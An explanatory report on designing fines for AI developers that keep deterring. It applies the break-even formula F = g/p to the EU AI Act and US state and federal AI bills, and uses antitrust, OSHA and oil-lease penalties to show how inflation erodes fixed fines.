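# Designing AI penalties that keep deterring under inflation and large-firm revenues

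## How is a fine meant to deter a company?

A fine is money that a public authority takes from a person or company for breaking a rule. Some fines exist mainly to punish, but those that regulators impose on businesses are mostly meant to deter violations by making their expected cost exceed the gain. Lawmakers who regulate artificial intelligence use fines as their predecessors did against polluters and price-fixing cartels. They give AI developers duties, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, and threaten to fine those who neglect these duties.

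Economists study such threats under the name of public enforcement of law. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) begin their short survey of the field, *law, public enforcement of*, by asking why the state should enforce the law when people who suffer harm can sue. They answer that victims will bring the case themselves if they know who injured them, and contract and accident law rely largely on such suits, but somebody has to investigate at public expense when victims cannot identify the culprit. A skipped safety test is an extreme case, because there is no victim until something goes wrong.

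### Weighing the gain against the expected fine

The eighteenth-century philosopher Jeremy Bentham held that the evil of a punishment "must be made to exceed the advantage of the offense". Economists then mostly ignored the subject until 1968, when Gary Becker published an essay that the National Bureau of Economic Research later reprinted in *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974). Becker assumed that people who break the law have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different costs and benefits, whereas other theories of the time looked for something peculiar in the criminal, from skull type to family upbringing. In his account, a person commits an offence if the expected benefit is greater than what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere. Becker wanted the analysis to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. It arguably suits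 companies better than burglars, since companies employ people to calculate costs and benefits.

A firm that breaks a rule gains an amount of money g and risks a fine F. The detection probability p is the chance that the authorities find the violation and sanction it. The firm therefore gains g − pF on average, where pF is the expected fine. Complying brings no extra gain, so a firm that cares only about the average outcome (economists call it risk-neutral) breaks the rule when g is greater than pF and complies when g is smaller. Becker's version uses utilities instead of dollars, which allows for offenders who dislike or enjoy gambles, but it reduces to this comparison when each dollar matters as much as the last.

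Setting g equal to pF and solving for F gives the smallest fine that removes the gain:

F = g/p

The break-even fine is the company's gain from breaking the law divided by the chance of being fined. Suppose an AI developer can save $20 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and the chance that the regulator finds out and imposes a fine is 10%. The break-even fine is then $20 million divided by 0.10, or $200 million. It is ten times the saving because the developer pays nothing nine times out of ten.

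Now suppose the fine is $1 million. Its expected cost is $100,000, or 0.5% of what the developer saves. Better enforcement would not make this fine a deterrent, because even if the regulator caught every violation, the developer would pay $1 million to save $20 million. Since p cannot exceed one, a fine smaller than the gain never deters on its own.

The formula assumes that the firm keeps its gain even when the regulator catches it. If the regulator also makes the developer run the skipped test at its full cost of $20 million, getting caught cancels the saving. The equation becomes (1 − p)g = pF, and the break-even fine falls from $200 million to $180 million. The difference is small at low detection rates because the firm usually isn't caught and keeps the money.

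Inside a company, an engineer or product manager decides to skip the test, while the shareholders bear the fine. Polinsky and Shavell treat this as a principal-agent problem and conclude that a firm facing the right expected fine has a reason to write contracts and monitor staff so that employees comply too. They add that when an employee can do far more damage than their assets could cover, the firm's internal penalties, which can only be monetary, may not be enough to deter that employee.

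### Harm or gain as the starting point

The break-even fine starts from what the firm gains. Much of the academic literature starts from what everybody else loses. Let h stand for the harm that a violation causes, in money. Polinsky and Shavell show that for a given detection probability the best fine is

F = h/p

because the expected fine is then p × h/p = h. On average the firm pays for all the harm it does, and it violates only if it gains more than others lose. On the economists' usual measure of welfare, which adds up gains and subtracts harms, that is the ideal result. If it costs the state a further sum k to impose the fine, the fine should be h/p + k, so that the firm bears that cost as well.

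Skipping a test may not cause harm, so in the developer's case h has to be an expected harm. If skipping the test raises the chance of a $5 billion accident by one percentage point, h is $50 million, and with p at 10% the harm-based fine is $500 million. The developer would save $20 million by skipping but faces an expected fine of $50 million, so it runs the test. A rival that would gain $80 million by skipping, perhaps because running the test would let a competitor launch first, would accept the expected $50 million fine and skip the test, and deterring it would take a fine of $800 million.

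The choice of rule therefore matters only when the firm's gain from a violation exceeds the harm to others. In that case a harm-based fine leaves the violation profitable, and a fine above g/p does not. When the harm exceeds the gain, h/p is larger than g/p, so a harm-based fine deters too. *Income-Dependent Punitive Damages*, an article by Perry and Kantorowicz-Reznichenko on the extra damages courts award to punish a wrongdoer, distinguishes "optimal deterrence", which makes wrongdoers bear the harm, from "absolute deterrence", which takes away the gain.

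Which aim is right depends on whether a violation could ever do more good than harm. In Becker's analysis, the two aims coincide if every offence harms others more than it benefits the offender, and if catching and punishing offenders costs nothing. The best policy is then to set penalties high enough to end all offences. Lawmakers who forbid something outright have usually made roughly that judgment already.

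A duty to run a test is less clear-cut. A test that costs $20 million and averts $5 million of expected harm is not worth running, but a $200 million fine would compel it anyway. Under the harm-based rule the fine would be $50 million and the expected fine $5 million, so the developer would skip the test and society would be better off. This is a fair objection to absolute deterrence wherever a rule is badly drawn. But the harm-based rule requires an estimate of expected harm, and nobody has one for a severe AI accident that regulators and developers would both accept. A developer that decides whether its own gain justifies the risk is also judging its own case. If lawmakers want the test run every time, the expected fine has to exceed the developer's gain from skipping it.

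Gain is not easy to measure either, and a break-even fine fails to deter if the court underestimates the gain even slightly. An earlier paper, Polinsky and Shavell's *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (1993), compares penalties based on gain and on harm when courts make mistakes. Suppose an act brings the offender $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950. If the penalty equals the estimate, the offender keeps $50 and goes ahead, whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. A penalty based on harm can still deter after much larger errors. If the court underestimated a $200,000 harm by half, the penalty would still be $100,000, far more than the gain.

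In an imaginary population of a million people, gains and harms each range from $1 to $100. With errors of at most $1 in measuring either quantity, penalties equal to the gain reduced social welfare by 32% from the best achievable level, while penalties equal to the harm reduced it by less than 1%. When the error in measuring harm grew to $25, the losses rose to 35% for gain-based penalties and 4% for harm-based ones.

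That result has a condition. Where offenders can foresee the court's mistakes, harm-based penalties are sure to do better only if the errors in measuring harm are small enough. Estimates of the harm from an AI accident could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred, far outside the range in the example. A fine of exactly g/p fails if anyone underestimates g or overestimates p, so a sensible drafter treats g/p as a minimum and sets the fine well above it. Where the aim is to stop every violation, setting the fine too high does little harm, except to an innocent firm that the regulator fines by mistake.

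Some American statutes already tie penalties to gain. Polinsky and Shavell cite the federal racketeering law, which allows fines of up to twice the gross profits of the offence, and an environmental provision that sets the penalty at no less than the economic value of the delay in complying. But a fine of twice the gain deters only if p, the probability of detection, is at least one half, and a fine equal to the gain deters only if the authorities catch every offender. At the developer's 10% chance of detection, the fine would have to be ten times the gain.

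### What the firm actually expects to pay

In these formulas, F is the amount the firm expects to pay, which is often much less than the figure in the statute. Most laws set a maximum fine and let the regulator or court choose the fine in each case. There is good reason to choose a lower one, because if every breach drew the maximum, a firm that had already committed a small violation would lose nothing more by committing a large one. The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, is to make penalties rise with the harm, which keeps most of them below the maximum. They also note that firms settle cases because settling lowers the penalty they expect. Suppose the developer faces a maximum of $200 million, exactly the break-even fine, and regulators typically impose a quarter of it. The expected fine is then $5 million against a gain of $20 million, so the developer skips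 the test.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, model compliance with India's data protection law. A firm complies if the yearly cost of doing so is less than ρ(F + L), where ρ is the joint probability of a breach and a sanction, F is the fine, and L is the damage to the firm's reputation. Including L is useful because customers and investors can punish a firm too. Their illustrative figures are a compliance cost of 100 million rupees, the law's maximum fine of 2.5 billion rupees for inadequate safeguards, a reputational loss of 1 billion rupees and a probability of 15%. Violating then costs 525 million rupees on average, about five times the cost of compliance, and the firm would comply at any probability above about 3%. They conclude that detection matters more than the size of the fine.

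But the example uses the maximum fine where it should use the fine the regulator is likely to impose. If the regulator imposed a tenth of the maximum, the threshold probability of detection would rise from 3% to 8%. Without the reputational loss, which a firm with no consumer brand might barely feel, a 15% chance of detection would make the expected fine 37.5 million rupees, well short of the cost of compliance. Detection matters a great deal, but the example does not show that the fine is big enough.

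A firm also acts on the odds it perceives, as Polinsky and Shavell point out. Hiring more inspectors may therefore take some time to increase deterrence, because firms must first notice that they are more likely to be caught. Deterrence depends on how much higher the expected fine is for violating than for complying, so wrongful fines weaken it as well as being unfair. If a developer that ran its test still faced a 1% chance of the same fine, skipping the test would add only nine percentage points of risk, and the break-even fine would rise from $200 million to about $222 million.

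Inflation also weakens a fine whose dollar amount is fixed in law. The fine's nominal value is the amount written in the law, and its real value is that amount adjusted for price rises. If prices rise 3% a year, a $200 million fine still has a nominal value of $200 million after ten years, but its real value falls to about $149 million in the money of the year the law passed. Meanwhile, the developer saves more dollars by skipping a test. A $20 million test would cost about $27 million by then if the prices of engineers and computing time rose at the general rate, which would raise the break-even fine to $269 million. A fine that was only just large enough to deter when the law passed would stop deterring within a year.

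Deterrence therefore holds only while g stays below pF, and three things can undermine it. Inflation shrinks F in real terms when lawmakers have fixed it as a sum of money. Firm size raises g because the same shortcut is worth more to a company with more sales at stake. If a week's delay for testing costs a small developer $2 million in lost profit and a large one $100 million, then at a 10% detection probability the break-even fines are $20 million and $1 billion. In this model size matters only through g, so two firms that save the same $20 million need the same fine, whatever their revenues. Poor detection lowers p, which raises the required fine in inverse proportion. For a developer that saves $20 million, a drop in the chance of a fine from 10% to 5% doubles the break-even fine from $200 million to $400 million, which may be more than some developers could pay.

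## What fines do AI laws threaten today?

The developer in the earlier example saved $20 million by skipping a test and faced a 10% chance of a fine, so only a fine above $200 million would deter it. Fines under current AI laws range from $1,000 a day, for failing to file a form in New York, to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover in the European Union. Whether a fine can reach $200 million depends on whether the law sets it as a fixed sum or a percentage, and whether it applies per violation or per day.

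The EU's AI Act sets fines for companies in *Article 99*, which covers most breaches, and *Article 101* (European Commission text), which covers providers of general-purpose AI models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, compared in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The main proposals in Congress are the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and a Senate bill by Brian Schatz and Mark Warner. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports the Senate bill's penalty.

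| Law or bill | Breach | Fine | Most that one breach lasting a year could cost | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Prohibited practices | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same: one fine | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Other duties | Up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | The same: one fine | Duties start in stages until August 2028 |
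| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Misleading the authorities | Up to €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | The same: one fine | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | Up to €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | The same: one fine | Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Reporting failures, or breaking the developer's own safety framework | Up to $1 million per violation | $1 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
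| New York RAISE Act | Reporting failures | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act | Not filing disclosures | $1,000 a day | $365,000 | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Any violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million for a first violation | Starts 1 January 2027, main duties a year later |
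| FRONTIER Act | Transparency, audit and verification duties | Up to $1 million per violation per day | $365 million | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | No disclosure statement on file | $10,000 a day | $3.65 million | Bill |
| FRONTIER Act | Disobeying an emergency order | Up to $10 million per violation per day | $3.65 billion, if the order stays in force | Bill |
| Schatz-Warner bill | Breaking the bill's safety rules | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | $91 million | Bill |

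### Sums and percentages in the EU

The 7% tier covers AI uses that the EU bans, such as social scoring. The 3% tier covers the duties on high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and the rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI. For undertakings, the percentage applies to worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year.

Because the higher figure counts, the fixed sums matter only to companies below a certain size. Dividing each sum by its percentage gives the turnover at which the two are equal:

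- €35 million / 7% = €500 million
- €15 million / 3% = €500 million
- €7.5 million / 1% = €750 million

Above these points, the percentage sets the maximum fine. A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.4 billion for a prohibited practice, far more than the €35 million fixed sum. Below these points, the fixed sum sets the maximum. A company with €200 million in turnover could be fined up to €15 million in the middle tier, or 7.5% of its turnover.

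For small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), the ceiling is instead whichever figure is lower. EU law defines SMEs as enterprises with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. An SME with €40 million in turnover risks at most €1.2 million in the middle tier. Read literally, the rule gives an independent start-up with 100 staff, no sales and a billion euros from investors a ceiling of zero, because 7% of zero turnover is zero.

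In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act to extend the lower-figure rule to small mid-caps. These are firms that have outgrown the small-business definition but have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. For a mid-cap with €120 million in turnover, the middle ceiling fell from €15 million to €3.6 million and the lowest from €7.5 million to €1.2 million. The change does not apply to prohibited practices, for which such a firm can still be fined up to €35 million, or 29% of its turnover. The Omnibus also allowed fines for companies that fail in their duties to others in a high-risk system's supply chain, and it postponed the high-risk rules.

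As a result, the €15 million in Article 99 now sets the maximum fine only for firms that are too big for the mid-cap rule and have less than €500 million in turnover. Inflation can reduce the real value of the EU's fixed sums, but this would affect few firms.

Article 101 matters most to the companies behind chatbots, and it has no small-firm rule. A model provider with €40 million in turnover therefore risks a €15 million fine, more than twelve times its ceiling in the middle tier of Article 99. The maximum fine for misleading the authorities is also higher. Article 99 puts this offence in the 1% tier, but a model provider that gives the Commission incomplete or misleading information, or ignores a request for information, risks the full 3%. However, the Commission can fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach.

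All these figures are maximums, and the articles differ in how officials set the actual fine. National authorities enforce Article 99 and must consider factors that include the firm's size, earlier fines for the same conduct, and "financial benefits gained, or losses avoided", which is the gain g in the break-even formula. The list doesn't include the detection probability p, although authorities must consider whether the firm reported the breach itself. Under Article 101, the Commission considers the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and any commitments the provider has made, but the article doesn't explicitly mention gain.

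### One sum per violation in the states

The three state laws apply their heavier duties to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California's clause, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces as *California § 22757.15* (2026), fines these developers for not publishing or sending a required document, making a false or misleading statement, not reporting a safety incident, or not following their own safety frameworks. A developer that saved $20 million by skipping a test promised in its framework would be fined at most $1 million, too little to deter it.

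New York's equivalent clause, *Section 1427* (2026), covers similar reporting failures and, like the Illinois law, raises the ceiling to $3 million for subsequent violations. Suppose a developer releases five models in a year without the required transparency reports. California could fine it up to $5 million. New York and Illinois could each seek $13 million if a court treated the last four releases as subsequent violations, rather than reserving the higher sum for breaches after a first judgment. But the fine for a single missing report would be no larger after a year than after a week, so a developer that has already missed the deadline has little financial reason to hurry.

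California legislators cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million before the bill passed (California State Assembly analysis). New York first passed fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut both by 90% to bring its law closer to California's (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). The same amendments set a fine of $1,000 a day for not filing disclosures (AI Law Wiki, *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*). At that rate, a developer that filed nothing for a year would owe $365,000.

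An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $100 million to train, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million, the same as New York's original figures. For a $1 billion model, they would have risen to $100 million and $300 million without any amendment to the law.

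### Fines that grow by the day

Representative Jay Obernolte and five cosponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, as Ripon Advance reported in *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its basic fine, like California's, is up to $1 million per violation, but the Act counts each day that a violation continues as a separate violation. One breach lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million. A breach lasting four weeks could cost $28 million, which is the most that ten separate violations would cost in New York or Illinois.

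For the developer that skipped the test, the maximum under the FRONTIER Act reaches the break-even level of $200 million after 200 days, compared with 800 days under the Schatz-Warner bill. A per-day maximum suits duties that a company can neglect for months, such as publishing a safety framework, because every further day of delay is expensive. It deters short violations much less. If the authorities found the skipped test after two weeks and the developer ran it at once, the maximum under the FRONTIER Act would be $14 million, less than the developer saved.

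It is also unclear when some breaches end. A failure to publish a report ends when the developer publishes it, but a false statement in a report could count as a breach only on the day of publication or on every day until someone corrects it. The FRONTIER Act has no rule for this case, so if the correction took a year, a court would have to decide whether the maximum fine was $1 million or $365 million.

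Warner's other bill avoids the problem by counting the days a model stays available, which anyone can observe. It would fine developers at least $100,000 for each of those days if they fail to register the model or to give the National Security Agency early access to it, according to the bill tracker PolicyRisk's page on the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill sets a minimum fine, while most of the other clauses set a maximum. A court can impose as little as it likes under a maximum of $1 million a day, but a minimum of $100,000 a day means a year's violation would bring a fine of at least $36.5 million.

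A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for deploying an advanced model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme. Biometric Update judged this high enough to "bite even the sector's largest companies" in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That is plausible for a long violation. But a large developer that would lose $100 million from a week's delay could release its model a week early, then comply, and owe a minimum of $7 million. A court would have to fine it far more than the minimum to remove the gain. Representative Nathaniel Moran's bill instead sets a maximum of $2 million per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9477*.

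The largest figure in any of these bills is the FRONTIER Act's fine of up to $10 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The Secretary of Commerce could issue such an order to suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would also bind the developer's affiliates and successors. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, so defying one throughout could cost up to $450 million. A final order lasts 90 days, so defying one could cost up to $900 million, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding of risk. Wilful violators would also face up to ten years in prison.

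Otherwise the FRONTIER Act gives larger developers more duties but not larger fines. Its top tier, for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, carries the same fine of $1 million a day as the lower tiers. The bill would let officials raise the revenue thresholds for inflation, but not the fines.

If it passed, the bill would also displace much of the state law. Rep. Trahan's office, in its *Section-by-Section Summary*, gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes the bill's preemption clause targets. State attorneys general could still sue, but under the federal clause with its daily count.

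### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. On 1 September it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, asking about safety, security and copyright. Mills, writing on 8 October, called these requests the first enforcement actions under the new powers. A company that ignores a request or answers misleadingly risks a fine of 3% of turnover, even if its models comply with every other rule.

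Before the Commission can fine a provider under Article 101, it has to send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The provider can then challenge a fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Many of the rules backed by Article 99's penalties do not apply yet. The bans on prohibited practices have applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since August 2026, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Each member state must report to the Commission every year on the fines it has imposed.

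Of the three state laws, only California's is in force, so New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone under theirs yet. In Congress, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that Schatz and Warner, with Senator Andy Kim, tried to force a Senate vote on their bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law by then.

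## What happened to fixed fines when prices rose?

Most of the American ceilings on AI fines are fixed sums, which inflation erodes. If prices rise at a constant yearly rate i, a fine of F has after t years a real value, in the money of the year the law passed, of

real value = F/(1 + i)^t

At 3% inflation, prices are about 1.344 times as high after ten years, so the real value of the $1 million fine falls to $744,000. It falls to $554,000 after twenty years and to half the original amount after a little over 23 years.

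The 3% rate is a guess, and recent inflation has been faster. US consumer prices rose 22.0% in the five years to October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026*, 2026), or about 4.1% a year. A $1 million fine enacted in October 2021 had therefore lost 18% of its value by October 2026 (1/1.22 is 0.82). Five more years at that pace would reduce its value to $672,000 in 2021 dollars.

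Inflation matters less when a fine was too small to begin with. California's maximum is already 200 times too small to deter the developer in the skipped-test example, so losing a quarter of its value makes little difference.

For past periods, multiplying the fine by the old price index and dividing by the new one gives the fine's real value without assuming a constant inflation rate. The real values below come from the Minneapolis Fed's *Consumer Price Index*, which runs from 1800 to 2026. Its figures for 2026 and for years before 1913 are estimates.

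### The Roman who paid in advance

The Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of 451 BC, set a fine of 25 asses (copper coins) for injuring another person. Some six centuries later, Aulus Gellius's *Noctes Atticae* (1927 translation) described an argument about the code between the jurist Sextus Caecilius and the philosopher Favorinus. Favorinus thought the fine absurd because 25 asses would not deter even a poor man. He cited the jurist Labeo's story of Lucius Veratius, who amused himself by slapping free men in the face while a slave followed with a purse and paid each victim 25 asses.

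Veratius had a detection probability of 100%, but he kept hitting people because the fine was smaller than the pleasure.

Caecilius answered that the fine had once been heavy, because the *as* of the Twelve Tables weighed a pound. A slap therefore cost 25 pounds of copper, and worse injuries, such as a broken bone, carried heavier penalties. By his account, the lawmakers chose a sensible sum and the coin then shrank. Favorinus's remark could also mean that Veratius was simply rich. We can't tell which explanation is right, because Gellius gives no date for Veratius and got the story third-hand.

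The Roman praetors, the magistrates in charge of the courts, declared the old fine obsolete and appointed arbiters to assess damages in each case. Damages assessed this way are set in current money, so inflation does not erode them. But someone has to work out the amount every time, and an offender cannot look it up beforehand.

### Antitrust fines

The Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels and monopolies, originally set a maximum fine of $5,000. Congress has raised the maximum four times, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. The table shows the maximum for a corporation just before and after each increase.

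| Year | Maximum before | In 2026 dollars | Maximum after | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1890 | none | none | $5,000 | $185,000 |
| 1955 | $5,000 | $62,000 | $50,000 | $622,000 |
| 1974 | $50,000 | $338,000 | $1 million | $6.76 million |
| 1990 | $1 million | $2.55 million | $10 million | $25.5 million |
| 2004 | $10 million | $17.6 million | $100 million | $176 million |
| 2026 | $100 million | $100 million | no change | $100 million |

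The first ceiling, $5,000, lasted 65 years. Prices barely moved for the first twenty, then doubled around the First World War, and by 1920 the ceiling was worth 45% of its original value. It recovered to 69% by 1933 because prices fell in the Depression, but inflation in the 1940s reduced it to a third of its original value. A company that fixed prices in 1954 faced a maximum fine of $62,000 in today's money, however large the cartel.

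When Congress did raise the maximum fine, it went well beyond inflation. In 1955, restoring the fine's 1890 value would have taken about $14,900, but Congress chose $50,000. In 1974, it set separate maximums for individuals and corporations. Keeping up with prices since 1955 would have taken $92,000. The maximum for individuals rose to $100,000, close to that amount, while the maximum for corporations rose to $1 million. Congress evidently thought the old corporate maximum had been far too low even before inflation eroded it.

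The Sherman Act is therefore the hopeful case. Congress has raised its maximum fine repeatedly, and the maximum is now more than 500 times its 1890 value in real terms. Inflation still eroded it for long stretches between increases, and it has lost 43% of its real value since 2004. That loss matters less than it would in most laws because, according to the FTC, the maximum can rise above $100 million to twice what the conspirators gained or twice what their victims lost. Those amounts are in current dollars, so this alternative limit keeps up with prices without any action by Congress.

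### Workplace safety fines

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) fines American employers for dangerous working conditions. In 1990 its maximum fines were $7,000 for a serious violation and $70,000 for a wilful or repeated one. They were still the same in the summer of 2016, although prices had risen 84%, so $7,000 bought only what $3,800 had bought in 1990.

In 1996 Congress told most federal agencies to start adjusting their fines for inflation, but it exempted the workplace safety statute and the tax, tariff and social security laws. Chen (2016), in *Inflation-Based Adjustments in Federal Civil Monetary Penalties*, searched the legislative record for a reason and found none. The change was part of a large budget bill, and the accompanying reports discussed only debt collection.

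Many other fines lost value, as OSHA's did. In *Civil Penalties* (2003), Congress's audit office, the GAO, counted 238 fines under the exempted laws and calculated that more than half would have to rise by at least 50% to catch up with prices, which means they had lost at least a third of their value.

The freeze ended in August 2016, after Congress dropped the exemption. OSHA (2016) raised both maximums by 78%, to $12,471 and $124,709, which brought them close to their 1990 value. Some older fines had lost too much value to be fully restored, because Congress had limited each catch-up increase to 150%. The Department of Labor's *Inflation Adjustment Act Interim Final Rules* (2016) give the example of a penalty for failing to report the end of compensation payments to an injured dockworker. It had risen by only $10 since 1927, to $110. Restoring its 1927 value would have required a fine of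 about $1,380, but the limit kept it to $275.

Adjusting a fine fully for inflation only restores the value the legislature first chose, so if OSHA's $7,000 fine was too low in 1990, its equivalent in today's dollars is too low as well. Barab (2023), in *OSHA enforcement*, argues that OSHA's fines are still often too low to change how medium and large companies behave, and notes that the agency had recently fined Amazon around $60,000 for several violations.

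### Oil and gas penalties

Companies drill and mine on federal land and in federal waters under leases. Several of the penalties for breaking the lease terms have not risen with inflation since Congress created them in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. On 3 September 2026 Representative Maxine Dexter introduced the *Penalties for Polluters Act* (2026) to raise them.

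A 1982 law on oil and gas royalties set a maximum criminal fine of $50,000. Prices are now about 3.5 times as high, so the maximum would have to be $173,000 to match its 1982 value. A bill would raise it to $320,000. The bill would also raise the main fine under the Mineral Leasing Act from $500,000 to $2.7 million, and the equivalent offshore fine from $100,000 to $1 million. All three maximums would then rise with consumer prices every year.

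The bill doesn't adjust its other amounts for inflation, but most of them are civil penalties, which agencies already adjust annually under a general 2015 law. A company today can therefore face a higher civil penalty than the old statute lists. The criminal fines are the clearest example here of penalties losing value, because the 2015 law doesn't cover them.

As with the Sherman Act, the proposed increases are larger than inflation alone would justify, nearly twice as large for the $50,000 fine. A legislature that revisits a fine after forty years is unlikely to do so just to restore its old value. The bill had not passed by early December and, like the AI bills, will lapse if it is not law when the current Congress ends.

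### Why legislatures let fines decay

A fixed fine loses value as prices rise unless legislators pass a law to increase it. Congress had too many old penalties, and too much other business, to amend them one at a time. In 1991, according to the GAO, the White House budget office sent Congress a list of almost 1,000 civil penalties with the increase each one needed.

The loss is also too gradual to notice. At 3% inflation, a $1 million fine loses about $29,000 of its value in the first year. No accident or scandal marks the moment when it stops deterring, and the officials who use it may not complain. When the GAO asked the five agencies with exempted penalties whether the amounts needed raising, four said no.

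There may have been a reason to leave maximum fines unchanged as prices rose. Regulators keep the maximum for the worst cases, so a fall in its real value does not immediately affect ordinary fines. Joseph Wright, deputy director of the budget office, made this point at a 1988 Senate hearing on a proposal to raise fines automatically every year. Because administrators do not always seek the maximum, he said, small regular increases "may serve no purpose at all". He also thought that calculating the increases would cost more than the extra revenue they brought in.

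Wright's argument is reasonable for routine violations. It is weak for rules like the AI laws, whose main purpose is to prevent rare and very serious violations, because a regulator would want the maximum fine in those cases.

Other officials at the hearing worried that people might not know what penalty they risked if the current figure appeared only in the government's official journal while the statute still had the old one. Michael Waldman of the campaign group Public Citizen, arguing for automatic increases, replied that a penalty left unadjusted for five years would lose 20% to 25% of its value at inflation of 4% to 5%. That is roughly how much prices would rise, and the loss in value would be 18% to 22%. As Chen describes, the subcommittee sided with the objectors and replaced the automatic increases with a report to Congress every five years, so each increase still needed its own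 law.

Inflation lowers a fixed fine in real terms, so regulated firms gain from delay without having to lobby openly for a cut. If somebody proposes an increase, they only have to help stop one bill. The public's loss is spread over millions of people who have never heard of the penalty. This is a standard explanation for why such laws aren't updated, and it fits the four cases, but there is little direct evidence for it. Nobody recorded who wanted the 1996 exemption for workplace safety, and inattention alone would have produced much the same history.

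The Treasury has little reason to object. The Congressional Research Service's *Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties for Inflation* cites an estimate that adjusted penalties would have brought in an extra $38 million to $61 million a year between 2000 and 2005, a tiny share of the federal budget. Dexter's bill tries to give others a financial interest in higher fines by sharing out the revenue above the old maximum. Half would go to the states, tribes and local governments that the violation harmed, and half to the bureaus that enforce the leases.

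Inflation is likely to erode AI fines as it did antitrust fines, and AI fines start with less support. The California and New York legislatures cut their maximum fines by 90%, so they seem unlikely to raise them every few years.

### Counting more violations

Even when the maximum fine per violation is low, the total can be high if the authorities can charge a firm with many violations. OSHA has the most experience of this. According to the law firm Constangy, in *Looks like penalties for OSHA violations will be even higher*, OSHA began in 1986 to cite some employers separately for each instance of a breach, which led to several multimillion-dollar fines. In Constangy's example, an employer has ten machines that lack a safety guard. At the 2023 maximums, it could owe $156,000 if cited for each machine, instead of $15,600 for a single citation. If the violations were wilful, it could owe $1.56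 million.

Counting ten violations separately multiplies a fine by ten, which more than makes up for the 46% that inflation took from OSHA's maximums between 1990 and 2016. But the agency seldom did this. OSHA's *Handling of Cases to Be Proposed for Violation By Violation Penalties* (1994) refers to "a limited number of cases", and the Department of Labor counted 8 in the 1994 fiscal year and 17 in 1995. OSHA reserved the method for the worst employers, such as those with a long record of violations or a deliberate disregard for safety. Other employers faced a single fine that was worth less each year. The agency did not extend separate counting to a range of serious but not wilful violations until 2023.

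Charging a firm per violation also takes work, because the agency has to prove each one. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated railways and road haulage, told the Senate in 1988 that small penalties often forced its staff to document large numbers of counts before the total would realistically deter anyone. In that case, inflation both weakened the fine and used up investigators' time, which left less of it for finding other violators and so presumably lowered the probability of detection.

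Courts and tribunals can reject a regulator's count of violations. OSHA issued multiple wilful citations to Eric Ho and two companies he controlled over asbestos work, but the decision in that case restricted the use of multiple citations. A society of safety engineers protested that the decision would limit OSHA's action against the worst offenders, according to *OSHA's egregious penalty policy under fire* in the trade magazine ISHN.

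Sometimes the statute caps the total fine, so counting more violations cannot raise it past that limit. The federal road safety agency could fine carmakers for each vehicle that broke certain rules, but only up to a fixed total for a related series of violations. In 1999 that total was $880,000, which the agency observed was less than a dollar a vehicle for a large fleet.

So the reply holds when the law fines each violation without an overall cap, the breach divides naturally into many violations, and the agency has the staff to prove them to a court that accepts the division. Missing AI reports divide reasonably well, since each model release needs its own report. A skipped safety test does not, because it is a single decision that California would have to count as 200 violations to reach the break-even fine.

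The FRONTIER Act's daily count avoids the argument over division, but inflation would still reduce the real value of the daily sum. After ten years of 3% inflation, if the cost of the test rose at the same rate, the developer could stay in breach for 269 days, instead of 200, before the maximum penalty reached the break-even level.

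## How can a fine be indexed, and how does indexing fail?

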